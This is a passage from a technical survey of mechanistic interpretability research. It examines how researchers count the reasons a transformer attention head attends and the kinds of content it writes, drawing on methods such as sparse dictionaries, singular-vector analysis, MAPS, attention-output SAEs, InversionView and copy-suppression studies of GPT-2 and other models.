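Another experiment in the same paper shows that counting subspaces can overstate the number of reasons a head has for attending. Lee and colleagues studied *filter heads*, which attend to the items in a list that belong to the category requested in the prompt. Their contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. Counting subspaces would give five reasons for attending, but "attends to items in the requested category" covers all five. Swapping keys within the combined five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item in another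 category, so the heads must also use features that these contrasts did not capture.

Contrastive covariance can therefore confirm a suspected reason and show how many dimensions it occupies, but it can't discover an unexpected one. A researcher who studied the line-width head by contrasting years with other numbers would learn nothing about line breaks. Lee and colleagues suggest looking for components without human supervision as the next step. They add that two components might make the head attend to the same token, and it would then be hard to say how they differ.

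### Learning pairs from the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made an early attempt to find reasons for attending without choosing them beforehand. For each layer they studied in GPT-2 small, they trained two sparse dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys. They trained these mainly to reproduce the attention pattern, rather than the queries and keys themselves as an ordinary SAE would, because much of the variation in attention scores is among tokens that receive almost no attention.

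The dictionaries identify features on each side but don't show which query features interact with which key features. Calculating a weight for every pair isn't enough, because two features that never occur together may still have a large weight. The model may even place such features close to each other because their overlap does no harm. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask with a number for every combination of query feature, key feature and head. Training pushed each number towards zero unless its combination helped to reproduce the attention pattern.

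Each dictionary had 2,400 features, and a layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so there were about 69 million combinations. In the three layers tested, the mask removed more than 99.9% of them and left between 25,000 and 51,000. Much of this reduction was easy, because between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary had stopped activating. Among the remaining features, the mask still removed 80% to 90% of the combinations.

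When Wynroe and Sharkey replaced the real attention patterns with the reconstructed ones, the model kept almost all its performance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since removing the patterns entirely did less harm than removing other parts of the model. A reconstruction can also be accurate without using the same units as the model, and the researchers could not interpret many of the learned features.

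Wynroe and Sharkey examined a head in layer 10 that earlier work had found to attend to names and copy them. A key feature active on names had strong connections to more than one query feature, including one active on prepositions and conjunctions and another active on titles that a name should follow. They call the second a qualitatively distinct reason for attending to names. By the definition used here, the two query features probably belong to one family, because both signal that a name is likely to come next and both direct attention to names. The two features may still help explain why the model has several name-copying heads. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that each head could handle some of the contexts where a name is likely and do something different in other contexts.

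One query feature was active on a large share of tokens and was hard to interpret at first. One of the key features it paired with most strongly was active only on the first token of the text. Such a pair switches a head off, so researchers need to exclude such pairs before counting a head's reasons for attending.

### Why the simplest QK features stalled

Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the vast table of pairs with a method they call *QK diagonalization*. Each learned QK feature has its own query detector and its own key detector. The first query detector interacts only with the first key detector, the second with the second, and so on. The reconstructed score is

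Σ_i g_i(q) h_i(k)

where g_i and h_i are the activations of the two detectors. If most are inactive for any given pair of tokens, the few remaining terms are candidate reasons for attending.

The original score is already a sum of d_head terms, each the product of a query entry and the matching key entry, so a reconstruction with that many terms would be no simpler than the head itself. Jermyn and colleagues therefore wanted far fewer than d_head active features, and they also wanted a normalised error in the attention pattern of about 0.25 or less.

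They could not find a setup that met both conditions with rank-one detectors, each of which is a single direction. In almost every variant they tried, around 1,000 features that performed induction accounted for nearly all of the effect on scores. When they modelled one head at a time, the other features were usually inactive. When they modelled all the heads in a layer together, the other features were active but tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. Adding more features did not reduce the error.

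The induction features were often easy to interpret. Some matched surnames, some matched syllables in words beginning with C or K, and some matched words for directions. But these may be narrow cases of one broader rule.

Jermyn and colleagues thought poor training might be responsible, but they suspected that a reasonable number of rank-one features can't reproduce how attention patterns form. They turned to features of higher rank, in which each detector produces several numbers and a dot product compares the two sets. One such feature could match many surnames at once. They reported no results for this version, so it is unclear whether it works. Luger and colleagues later clustered a head's query and key activations across many texts instead.

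### When singular vectors line up with features

Another approach takes its candidate reasons directly from the weights, using the pairs of query and key directions in the singular value decomposition of W_QK. This requires no training, but it isn't obvious why the model would use these directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask when it would.

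A toy network was trained to store features in a small space and, with one attention head, to attend whenever chosen pairs of features were present. With 20 features in ten dimensions and a single pair of interest, the head's strongest query direction aligned with one feature of the pair and its strongest key direction with the other. W_QK has to map the key feature close to the query feature to score the pair highly, and respond weakly to everything else to avoid false matches.

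They also proved a version of this result. Let x_1 and y_1 be the query and key features of interest, and let the columns of X and Y be all the features that can appear on each side. For a target attention pattern that responds to this one pair, and with features that occur independently, the best W_QK has rank one. Its singular directions are proportional to

(X X^T)^−1 x_1 and (Y Y^T)^−1 y_1

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, X X^T and Y Y^T are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular directions point exactly along x_1 and y_1. If some directions are crowded, the inverse matrices tilt the singular directions away from the crowded ones.

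Franco and colleagues measured the unevenness of SAE features in GPT-2 and found values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Their theorem for uneven features assumes a value below 0.5, so it doesn't cover GPT-2. They therefore simulated uneven features across a similar range, and found that the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75 even near the top of that range. This is encouraging, but the simulation used a small artificial head with only four pairs to learn.

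A head with several reasons is harder. In the toy network, up to as many pairs as the head had dimensions could each align with a singular direction of their own. But Franco and colleagues gave every pair a different target strength, and this makes the problem easier. The earlier worked example had a head with two equally strong matches, ingredients with dishes and judges with courts:

W_QK / √d_head = 4(g m^T + j c^T)

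The same matrix can also be written as

4 [ (g + j)/√2 · (m + c)^T/√2 + (g − j)/√2 · (m − c)^T/√2 ]

Both are valid singular value decompositions. In the second, every direction mixes cooking with law, although the head's two reasons are entirely separate. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but when two strengths are nearly equal, a small change to the weights can rotate the singular directions by a large angle.

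Singular directions are also unreliable when there are more reasons than dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs of features to match. The strongest pairs kept their own directions, while the weakest all shared the direction with the smallest singular value. As a result, the head could match a feature from one weak pair with a feature from another. One singular direction may therefore carry several reasons, as in the earlier rank-one example.

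In a real model, researchers don't know the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular directions match features and only a few relevant features are present, then a few directions should account for most of the attention. They measured *relative attention*, the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens:

s_j − (1/(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} s_i

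where s_j is the score of source j and m is the number of sources. This handles the competition between sources better than a single score does.

They used a common test called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four singular directions were typically enough to reach the relative attention of heads known to help with this task. This number fell during training, and it was also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2. The sparsity disappeared when they rotated the directions at random but kept the singular values, so it was not a by-product of a few large singular values. The largest contributions often came from directions with the smallest singular values, so a researcher who examined only a head's strongest directions could miss its reason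 for attending.

The count of one to four is the smallest number of contributions whose sum reaches the total. Contributions can be negative, so the count may leave out larger ones that cancel each other. More importantly, the count covers only one attention decision. A head could use only one direction in each text and still have many reasons for attending, if the direction changed from text to text.

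### Tracing one head across prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made this comparison with a method called ACC++. Starting from one head and one pair of tokens, it works as follows:

1. Write the destination vector as the sum of everything that earlier components added to it.
2. Project each component's output onto each of the head's query-side singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate *signal*.
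3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, after the softmax and with all competing sources included.
4. Remove the signals in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The same procedure finds signals at the source when it uses key-side directions. ACC++ first rotates the token vectors to account for rotary embeddings, so the same W_QK applies at every position. Removing the selected signals is enough to stop the head from attending as it did, which makes this a stronger test than listing contributions to a score. But the method removes signals one at a time without checking every combination, so a smaller set might also have been enough. It also sets its threshold by a rule of thumb.

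Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal and judge whether it fitted the texts that activated the signal. They called a signal interpretable if the model accepted its description more often for these texts than for random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing the test means only that a description is better than chance, and all the signals came from prompts for indirect object identification.

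The clearest result is for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which copies the name that should come next. In some prompts the correct name is the second of the two at the start, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair, and the copying head used this signal to find the name. When the correct name came first, that signal couldn't identify it, so the head relied on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. The combined signals reaching the head at the final token had a negative cosine similarity between the two kinds of prompt.

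This is closer to a head with alternative reasons for attending than the box experiment is, because different signals drive the attention in different texts. Sorting attention patterns would have missed the difference, since in both cases the head attends from the last token to the correct name. But both sets of signals concern a name's place in a repeated structure and help with the same task, so they look more like two ways of doing one job than unrelated reasons. The negative similarity might arise from opposite ends of the same singular direction, since two negative factors multiply to a positive score.

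Franco and colleagues traced equivalent prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT. The traces grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, because the model used many of the same components across languages, but often with language-specific signals. A head that uses one signal to find a name in French and another in Portuguese has two sets of matches in its weights, but "finds the name that should come next" describes both.

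## Detecting several kinds of written information

A head's output is a vector, and later layers can read it along many directions at once. Researchers can test whether a head writes one kind of content or several by examining W_OV or by recording what the head writes while the model processes text. W_OV also covers tokens that the head never attends to, so the two approaches often give different counts of the kinds of content.

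### Projecting W_OV onto the vocabulary

Most directions in the residual stream have no obvious meaning, but every token in the vocabulary supplies two that do. One is its embedding, e_s for a token s. The other is the direction u_t along which the final layer reads the logit of a token t. Combining them with W_OV gives a score for each pair of tokens:

M(s,t) = u_t^T W_OV e_s

This score is roughly how much the head would raise the logit of t if it gave all its attention to s and its output went straight to the final layer. A head that copies names has high scores where s and t are the same name.

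Heads in later layers read embeddings that earlier layers have already added to. Researchers often account for part of this by passing e_s through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by W_OV. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) call this version the effective OV circuit in *Successor Heads*.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has 2.5 billion scores. The singular value decomposition can summarise them by splitting W_OV into terms that each read one direction, v_k, and write one direction, w_k. In 2022, researchers projected singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's weights onto the vocabulary and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each. Most of these lists had a clear theme. In one late-layer head, the themes were mainly about reading, writing and social media.

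A head with many themes may still have only one function. Suppose W_OV copies whatever lies in a 64-dimensional subspace and ignores the rest. All 64 of its nonzero singular values are then equal, so any set of 64 perpendicular directions in the subspace gives a valid decomposition. Each direction would produce its own list of tokens, and some lists might look like distinct topics, even though the head only writes what it reads. A researcher could notice this by comparing v_k with w_k, which are identical in a head that only copies.

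As with W_QK, the singular vectors of W_OV can fail to reveal some of a head's functions when the head implements more mappings than its rank, and they are unstable when the singular values are nearly equal. In GPT-2 medium, however, the singular values of W_OV were fairly well spaced.

More recent work treats these directions as separate units. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into singular directions and describes independent computations within a single head, using standard tasks such as indirect object identification. This is evidence against treating a head as indivisible, but several directions that help with one task may all belong to one job. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) found that both the smallest and the largest singular values of trained weight matrices differ from those expected of random matrices. The finding concerns transformer weight matrices in general, but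 it is another reason to examine a head's weaker directions as well as its strongest.

### Scoring heads against known relations

Instead of looking for themes, researchers can test each head against a list of relations between tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, call their version of this test MAPS. They collected pairs for 20 relations in four categories:

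- algorithmic, such as copying a word or giving its first letter
- knowledge, such as a country and its capital
- linguistic, such as an adjective and its comparative
- translation, from English into French or Spanish

A head's score for a relation R is the share of pairs (s,t) for which t is among the k tokens with the highest M(s,t). In most models, k is 1 for the two copying relations and 10 for the others. It is larger for the Llama models because their vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing R if its score is at least 15%. The same test with the sign of M reversed is used to look for heads that suppress t.

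To check that the threshold was not too easy to pass, Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. No random matrices passed in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, five passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads.

Removing the heads that MAPS picked out usually damaged the matching task. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 highest-scoring heads for capitals cut accuracy on that task from 97% to zero, while removing random heads cut it only to 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models, where removing 54 heads for English-to-Spanish translation did not hurt performance.

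Elhelo and Geva say that heads often implement several relations, and report how many cover more than one category:

| Model | Share of classified heads covering more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

The share of heads with more than one relation must be at least as high, because two relations in the same category count once here. In GPT-2 xl, the head counts for the individual relations add up to 435, so the 250 classified heads have an average of at least 1.7 relations each.

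The decline with size fits the idea that models with more heads need fewer heads that combine jobs. But the two Llama models have the same share despite their very different sizes, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that grouped-query attention may explain the smaller one's low figure. The relations tested also differed, as the Llama tests included translation but left out the relation between a year and the next, which 47 heads in GPT-2 xl implemented.

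### Why weights alone overcount

One problem is that a single rule can satisfy several relations. The list of capitals for GPT-2 xl has 43 pairs, and a head passes if it ranks the capital among its top ten tokens for seven countries. A head that writes words associated with a country could pass both this test and the one for languages, because "Paris" and "French" are both associated with "France". Counting categories instead of relations solves this case but not others. A head that writes words of similar meaning might link "vague" to "obscure", which is a linguistic relation, and "tiger" to "animal", which counts as knowledge.

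Another problem, described earlier, is that a head may seldom use some of what its weights encode. Based on its weights, head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for copying names. Elhelo and Geva also scored the head's actual outputs. The score was only 0.23 when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 when the prompt first gave examples of names followed by the same names. The head can copy names in both prompts, but in the first it probably gives the name too little attention.

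A broader comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers forced each head in Llama-3.1 8B to attend to the word in question, scores from weights usually correlated well with scores from outputs, at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. Many correlations stayed high when the heads could attend freely, but the correlation for giving a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Interference weights may inflate the count further, since some connections in M arise by accident from overlapping features.

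MAPS can also undercount. It covers only relations between single tokens, so it misses idioms and information about position. It also works less well in early layers, where heads write intermediate information that may not resemble any output token.

Elhelo and Geva tried to catch jobs that were not on their list by having GPT-4o describe each head. For every token they calculated

|W_OV e_s| / |e_s|

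which shows how strongly W_OV responds to it. They gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens with the highest values and the top five outputs for each. It described a pattern in 62% of heads across GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head in Pythia extended periods of time, from weeks to months and from months to years. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present in 80% of cases, and most of its mistakes were patterns that the reviewers couldn't see. But a head's strongest 30 tokens may all belong to one job, so this procedure is better at naming a head's main job than at finding a minor one.

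### Splitting outputs into features

Recordings of a head's output avoid the problem of unused weights. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on every attention layer of GPT-2 small. They used each head's output just before W_O, which is a weighted sum of the values the head read. Each sum has 64 entries, so concatenating the sums from a layer's 12 heads gives a vector of 768 entries.

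The order of the entries lets researchers trace a feature back to particular heads. The direction d_i of feature i has a separate block of 64 entries for each head, d_{i,1} to d_{i,12}. The share of the feature that belongs to head k is the length of its block divided by the total length of all the blocks:

h(i,k) = |d_{i,k}| / Σ_j |d_{i,j}|

If a feature were spread evenly across the heads, each would have a share of about 8%. A head can dominate a feature without having a very high share, because the formula adds lengths, not squared lengths. For example, if one block of a unit-length direction has length 0.9 and the other blocks are equal in length to each other, that head accounts for 81% of the squared length but has a share of only 38%.

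This formula uses only the SAE's weights. Kissane and colleagues also traced where a feature's activation came from in a particular text. The SAE computes the activation by taking a weighted sum of the 768 entries and then applying a threshold. The sum splits into one part per head, and each part splits again into contributions from the source tokens. For a feature that was active in text about pets, words such as "dog" and "canine" supplied most of the activation.

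They then took the ten features with the highest share for each head in GPT-2 small. One of the researchers inspected the features of all 144 heads and judged whether they were related:

| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More than two groups, or no clear grouping | 118 |

Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

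### Testing the 90% estimate

Kissane and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head is mixed, while a head with ten related features might still have another job that they don't reveal. This reasoning is sound if the annotator can reliably recognise an unrelated feature, but annotators can make mistakes in several ways.

Kissane and colleagues checked 30 features in each layer of GPT-2 small and found that about 80% were interpretable. Suppose every head had only one job, uninterpretable features occurred at random, and the annotator counted each of them as unrelated. The chance that all ten features of a head would look related would then be 0.8^10, or 11%. This would give about 15 heads, close to the 14 observed.

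The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the same assumption fails for the next row of the table. It predicts that 68% of heads would have at most two exceptions, but only 22 of 144 (15%) did. Uninterpretable features could explain why so few heads had ten related features, but not why 85% had at least three that didn't fit. The result still supports widespread mixing if we allow each head up to two exceptions.

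The choice of description matters more. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 track the subject of the text and raise the logits of words related to it. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reasonably call it a single "context" head. They call this label conservative, but it raises the count of polysemantic heads, which weakens the claim that 90% is a minimum.

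A single attention head that copies tokens may write hundreds of different features. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues selected 586 features that seemed to belong to an induction head. Each was expected to predict one particular token, such as "board", when that token had followed the current one earlier in the text. They tested whether a feature stayed inactive the first time a pair such as "black" and "board" appeared and became active when "black" appeared again. Of the 586 features, 450 passed in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 features from a control group.

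Counting each feature as a separate kind of content would give this head 450 kinds, even though a single rule, "writes the token that followed the current token last time", covers them all. The annotator avoided this error for well-known types of head, and identified induction heads in GPT-2 small by looking at their features together. An unfamiliar general rule would be harder to recognise from ten examples.

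A feature's description may also include what makes the head attend. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, and the features of head 1 suggested that it copies mainly when at least two preceding tokens match, as in "A B C … A B". Kissane and colleagues confirmed this with random tokens. Head 1 gave the token to be copied less than 0.3 of its attention when one token matched, and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5 gave it about 0.7 when only one token matched. In real text, corrupting all but the last token of the match reduced head 1's average attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still averaged 0.43.

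Both heads copy the information they attend to, so they differ in where they attend. This difference appeared in an analysis of outputs because people interpret a feature from the texts that activate it, and those texts depend on the attention pattern. A head that copied in two unrelated situations could therefore seem to write two kinds of content, even though its output-value circuit followed a single rule.

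The SAEs also cover whole layers, and the top ten lists favour features that come mostly from one head, so they leave out jobs that several heads share. For example, a feature for questions beginning with "Which" drew on three heads in the two-layer model.

The count of 144 heads applies only to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model, and found that 66% of the SAE's sampled features were interpretable. The MAPS results for larger models don't show whether the 90% figure also holds for them, because they measure different things and include only heads that match a listed relation.

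### What ablation adds

The top SAE features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it performs two unrelated tasks. It seemed to copy digits, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses, such as the apparently random characters after "pic.twitter.com/". Kissane and colleagues tested this without relying on SAEs. They wrote a set of prompts for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 2 increased the model's loss the most on both sets.

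This is strong evidence that the head has two uses, and an analyst's choice of features can't explain it. But removing the whole head removes its attention and what it writes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the query-key side or the output-value side is mixed. The tasks suggest that the output-value side is, because the digit is already in the prompt but plausible characters for a new web address usually are not, so copying alone would not be enough for both. A direct test would compare the vectors that the head writes in the two tasks. Breaking down the attention scores would show whether it also attends for two different reasons.

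### Successor heads

Successor heads are a useful case for examining what counts as different content. A successor head reads a token from an ordered sequence, such as "Monday", and writes the next one, "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues tested the effective OV circuit of each head on eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters. They classified a head as a successor head if it scored the correct successor above every other member of the sequence for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

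There is evidence that the head with the highest score in Pythia-1.4B handles several of the eight sequences with one rule, rather than a separate mapping for each. Some features of an SAE trained on the output of the model's first MLP layer represent a token's place in its sequence, modulo 10. One is active for "2", "32", "February" and "second". Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted some of the feature for 5 and added the same amount of the feature for 7. The head then gave its highest score to "eighth", as it would for "seventh".

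When the new position was higher than the old one, this kind of edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. It did not work for days or letters. The head therefore seems to use shared features for at least some sequences. This is a better reason to group them than a person being able to describe them together.

Gould and colleagues also examined the head in ordinary text. They took 128 passages of 512 tokens and replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. They then sorted the cases in which this made the model's prediction worse:

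| Behaviour | Token the head reads | Token that comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | "14" | "15" |
| Greater-than | "first" | "third" |
| Acronym | "Defense" | "OSD" |
| Copying | Any token | The same token |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss from the head. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four behaviours.

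Greater-than probably isn't a separate kind of content. When the head reads "first", its output-value weights raise later members of the sequence more than earlier ones. So it may write much the same vector whether the text continues with "second" or "third", and the researchers classify the case only by which word comes next. The features for position don't produce this bias, so the head must use some other numerical information. Even so, the description "writes what comes later in the sequence" fits both behaviours.

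Acronyms are a much clearer case of different content. Adding one to a position in a sequence doesn't turn "Defense" into "OSD", so W_OV needs another mapping. The head also has to attend to a different kind of token, and Gould and colleagues didn't examine how its query-key side does this. They called the combination of succession and acronyms the cleanest example of polysemanticity in a language model at the time. They noted that both tasks can occur in the same context, since "the First Limited Corporation" could be followed by "Second" or "FLC".

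Copying would also need its own mapping, since a head that reads "14" can't favour both "14" and "15" equally. But the evidence that the head copies is weak. A case counted as copying if the next token had appeared before and was among the five tokens the head attended to most. That can happen by chance, and the head could have improved the prediction by lowering the logits of wrong tokens instead. Copying almost never occurred in the cases where removing this head lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head did.

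### Finding inputs with the same output

SAEs and lists of relations both describe an output using units chosen or learned in advance. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead look for different inputs that produce nearly the same output. If changing some property of the input barely changes the output, the output carries little information about that property.

Let z be an output that a head produced for one text, and f(x) its output for another text x. The method looks for the set

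{ x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where D measures the distance between two outputs and ε is a threshold that the researchers choose. There are far too many texts to try them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second model to generate candidates from z. They run each candidate through the original model and measure its distance from z. A poor generator may miss some members of the set, but it can't add false ones. The last step is for a person to read the texts and work out what they have in common.

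One test of the method used a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. By the end of the first layer, the vector at the letter after the bar contains both the letter's identity and its count. The head in the second layer attends from the colon to this letter.

Huang and colleagues found that that head's output for a text with three occurrences of "g" was almost the same as for texts with three occurrences of "c" or "m". The head therefore passes on the count and largely discards the letter, although it reads a vector that contains both. They then replaced the outputs of the heads with those from texts with a different count, which confirmed that the prediction depends on this route.

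This method separates what a head writes from why it attends more cleanly than descriptions of SAE features do. The earlier toy head writes "French" whether it attends from an ingredient to a dish or from a judge to a court, so a search based on its output would return both kinds of text. If a head instead wrote "French" in some texts and "plural" in others, the property shared by the search results would depend on the starting text.

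To find mixed heads this way, researchers would need to start from many varied texts. Huang and colleagues also applied the method to head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the name-copying head, and found that the texts in the set shared the name the model should predict next. But they trained the generator only on indirect object identification sentences, so the search could not have revealed what the head writes on other kinds of text.

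The threshold ε also affects the result. A small ε makes minor differences look like content, and a large one can hide information that later layers use. For the name-copying head, the distance depended only on the angle between the two outputs, so it ignored any information in their magnitude. Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the texts in a set had something coherent in common, so the result depends partly on the reader's judgement.

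## Heads examined on both sides

Most of the methods so far either examine one side of a head at a time or ablate the whole head. Researchers can separate the two sides in a single experiment by running a model on two texts and exchanging only the head's attention pattern, or only its values, between them.

### Exchanging patterns and values

Call the texts A and B, and suppose they have the same number of tokens. If the pattern comes from text P and the values from text V, the head's output at the destination t is

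O(P,V) = Σ_s a_P(t,s) v_s(V)

where v_s(V) is W_OV x_s in text V. There are four runs: one for each text as it stands, and one for each exchange. As an example, take an idealised head that attends to the name that should come next and copies it, with these two texts:

- A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- B: "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to"

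The right answer is the first name in A and the second name in B.

| Pattern from | Values from | Name the head copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Mary |
| B | A | John |
| A | B | Anna |
| B | B | Paul |

The output is linear in the pattern and in the values, so the difference between the two original runs splits exactly into three parts:

O(B,B) − O(A,A) = [O(B,A) − O(A,A)] + [O(A,B) − O(A,A)] + Σ_s (a_B(t,s) − a_A(t,s)) (v_s(B) − v_s(A))

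The brackets give the effect of changing the pattern alone and the values alone. The final sum is an interaction, which appears only when both change. Starting from text A, there are several possible results:

- If only the new pattern changes the output, the head reads different positions in the two texts, but each position supplies the same content in both.
- If only the new values change it, the head reads the same positions in both texts and finds different content there.
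- If neither changes it alone but both together do, the interaction is large. This happens when B's pattern reads a position that holds something useful only in B.
- If changing both has no effect, the head writes the same thing in both texts.

None of these results measures how many reasons a head has for attending to a position or how many kinds of content it writes. The name-copying head follows one rule on each side, yet both exchanges change its output. Two reasons for attending to the same position also produce the same attention pattern.

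To compare why a head attends where it does in two cases, researchers have to swap something smaller than the attention pattern, such as the queries alone. For example, the earlier toy head matches ingredients with dishes and judges with courts. If a judge's query is swapped into a text that contains a dish, the score is 0 and the dish's share of the attention falls from 0.93 to 0.20. If one broad match covered both cases, the dish would keep most of its attention.

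The exchange can fail when A and B differ in length. A pattern is a list of weights by position, so if B is longer than A, some of B's weights have no matching position in A and the rest no longer sum to one. Even with equal lengths, the weight for a name in B may be applied to "the" in A. Sentence templates solve this for narrow tasks, but two unrelated behaviours, such as the digit copying and web addresses of head 10.2, have no natural alignment.

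Other heads can also hide the result if researchers measure the model's answer instead of the head's own output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, removed the three heads that do most of the name copying in GPT-2 small. The logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name) fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Their method, *path patching*, limits this problem by holding the other heads at their original activity while a change travels from one chosen component to another. Heads after the second component can still react, however.

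A small effect may also mean that the computation spans several heads. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the value and output components seem to be spread across a layer's heads, much like the query and key components.

### One rule on each side

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is the best-documented case of a head with one main rule on each side. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that when earlier layers predict that a word will repeat, the head lowers that word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

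They checked the output-value side by calculating how much the head would change each logit if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, when a token received more than a tenth of the head's attention, it was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

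For the query-key side, they used the logit direction u_p of a predicted token p as the query input. As the key input they used ê_s, the embedding of a source token s after the first MLP layer. The score, before the usual scaling, is then

u_p^T W_QK ê_s

For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring source was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the query input was the token's embedding after the first MLP layer, so the head seems to respond to the model's prediction, not just to the current token. The second test was needed because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so the first result could also have come from a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token.

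McDougall and colleagues then replaced each side of the working head with a simplified rule:

- On the output-value side, they kept only the part of each source's contribution that lowered the logit of that source token.
- On the query-key side, they kept the contributions of the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.

They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share of the head's effect explained is

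1 − (average divergence with the rule / average divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out)

| Simplified side | Share of effect explained |
|---|---|
| Query-key only | 95.2% |
| Output-value only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The rule therefore misses more of what the head writes than of where it reads, although the query-key filter is fairly permissive, letting through about 50 tokens in a text of 1,000.

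Some of the missing output probably fits a slightly broader rule. In 42% of the strongly attended cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In nine-tenths of those, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" for "prisons". The simplified rule discards part of this suppression because it keeps only the attended token's direction.

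The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. The rule explained 82% of the head's effect when the researchers used the average change in the model's loss, but only 45% when they kept increases and decreases from cancelling out. They also found that the same restrictions preserve more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which makes 76.9% less remarkable, though head 10.7 still scored highest.

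A stricter test of the query left more of the head's effect unexplained. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention scores using only the part of the query along the logit direction of the token being read, they preserved just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. The rest of the query evidently matters, but they don't know what it represents. It mattered most in the same cases where the logit direction mattered, and cases where it alone was important were rare. They should have been common if it were an unrelated reason for the head to attend, though it might still be a second reason.

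Earlier studies had found heads of this type in two tasks and given them two names. Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a *negative name mover* because it lowered the logit of the correct name. Olsson and colleagues had described heads that suppress the continuation of a repeated sequence, the reverse of induction. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both behaviours. One rule explains both, so counting tasks would overstate the number of separate mechanisms in the head.

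Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation between heads. After Wang and colleagues removed the name-copying heads, head 10.7 had less copying to suppress, so it lowered the correct name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11.

### Varied matches with uniform copying

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found the best candidates for heads that attend for several reasons but write one kind of content. They used HeadVis, a tool that shows a head's attention on many texts and breaks individual attention scores and outputs into features.

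One candidate is the rhyme-matching induction head described earlier, which finds the line break after "dream" by the sound of that word but copies the line break literally. The head also performs ordinary induction. For example, at a later "I'm", it attends to the token that followed the earlier "I'm".

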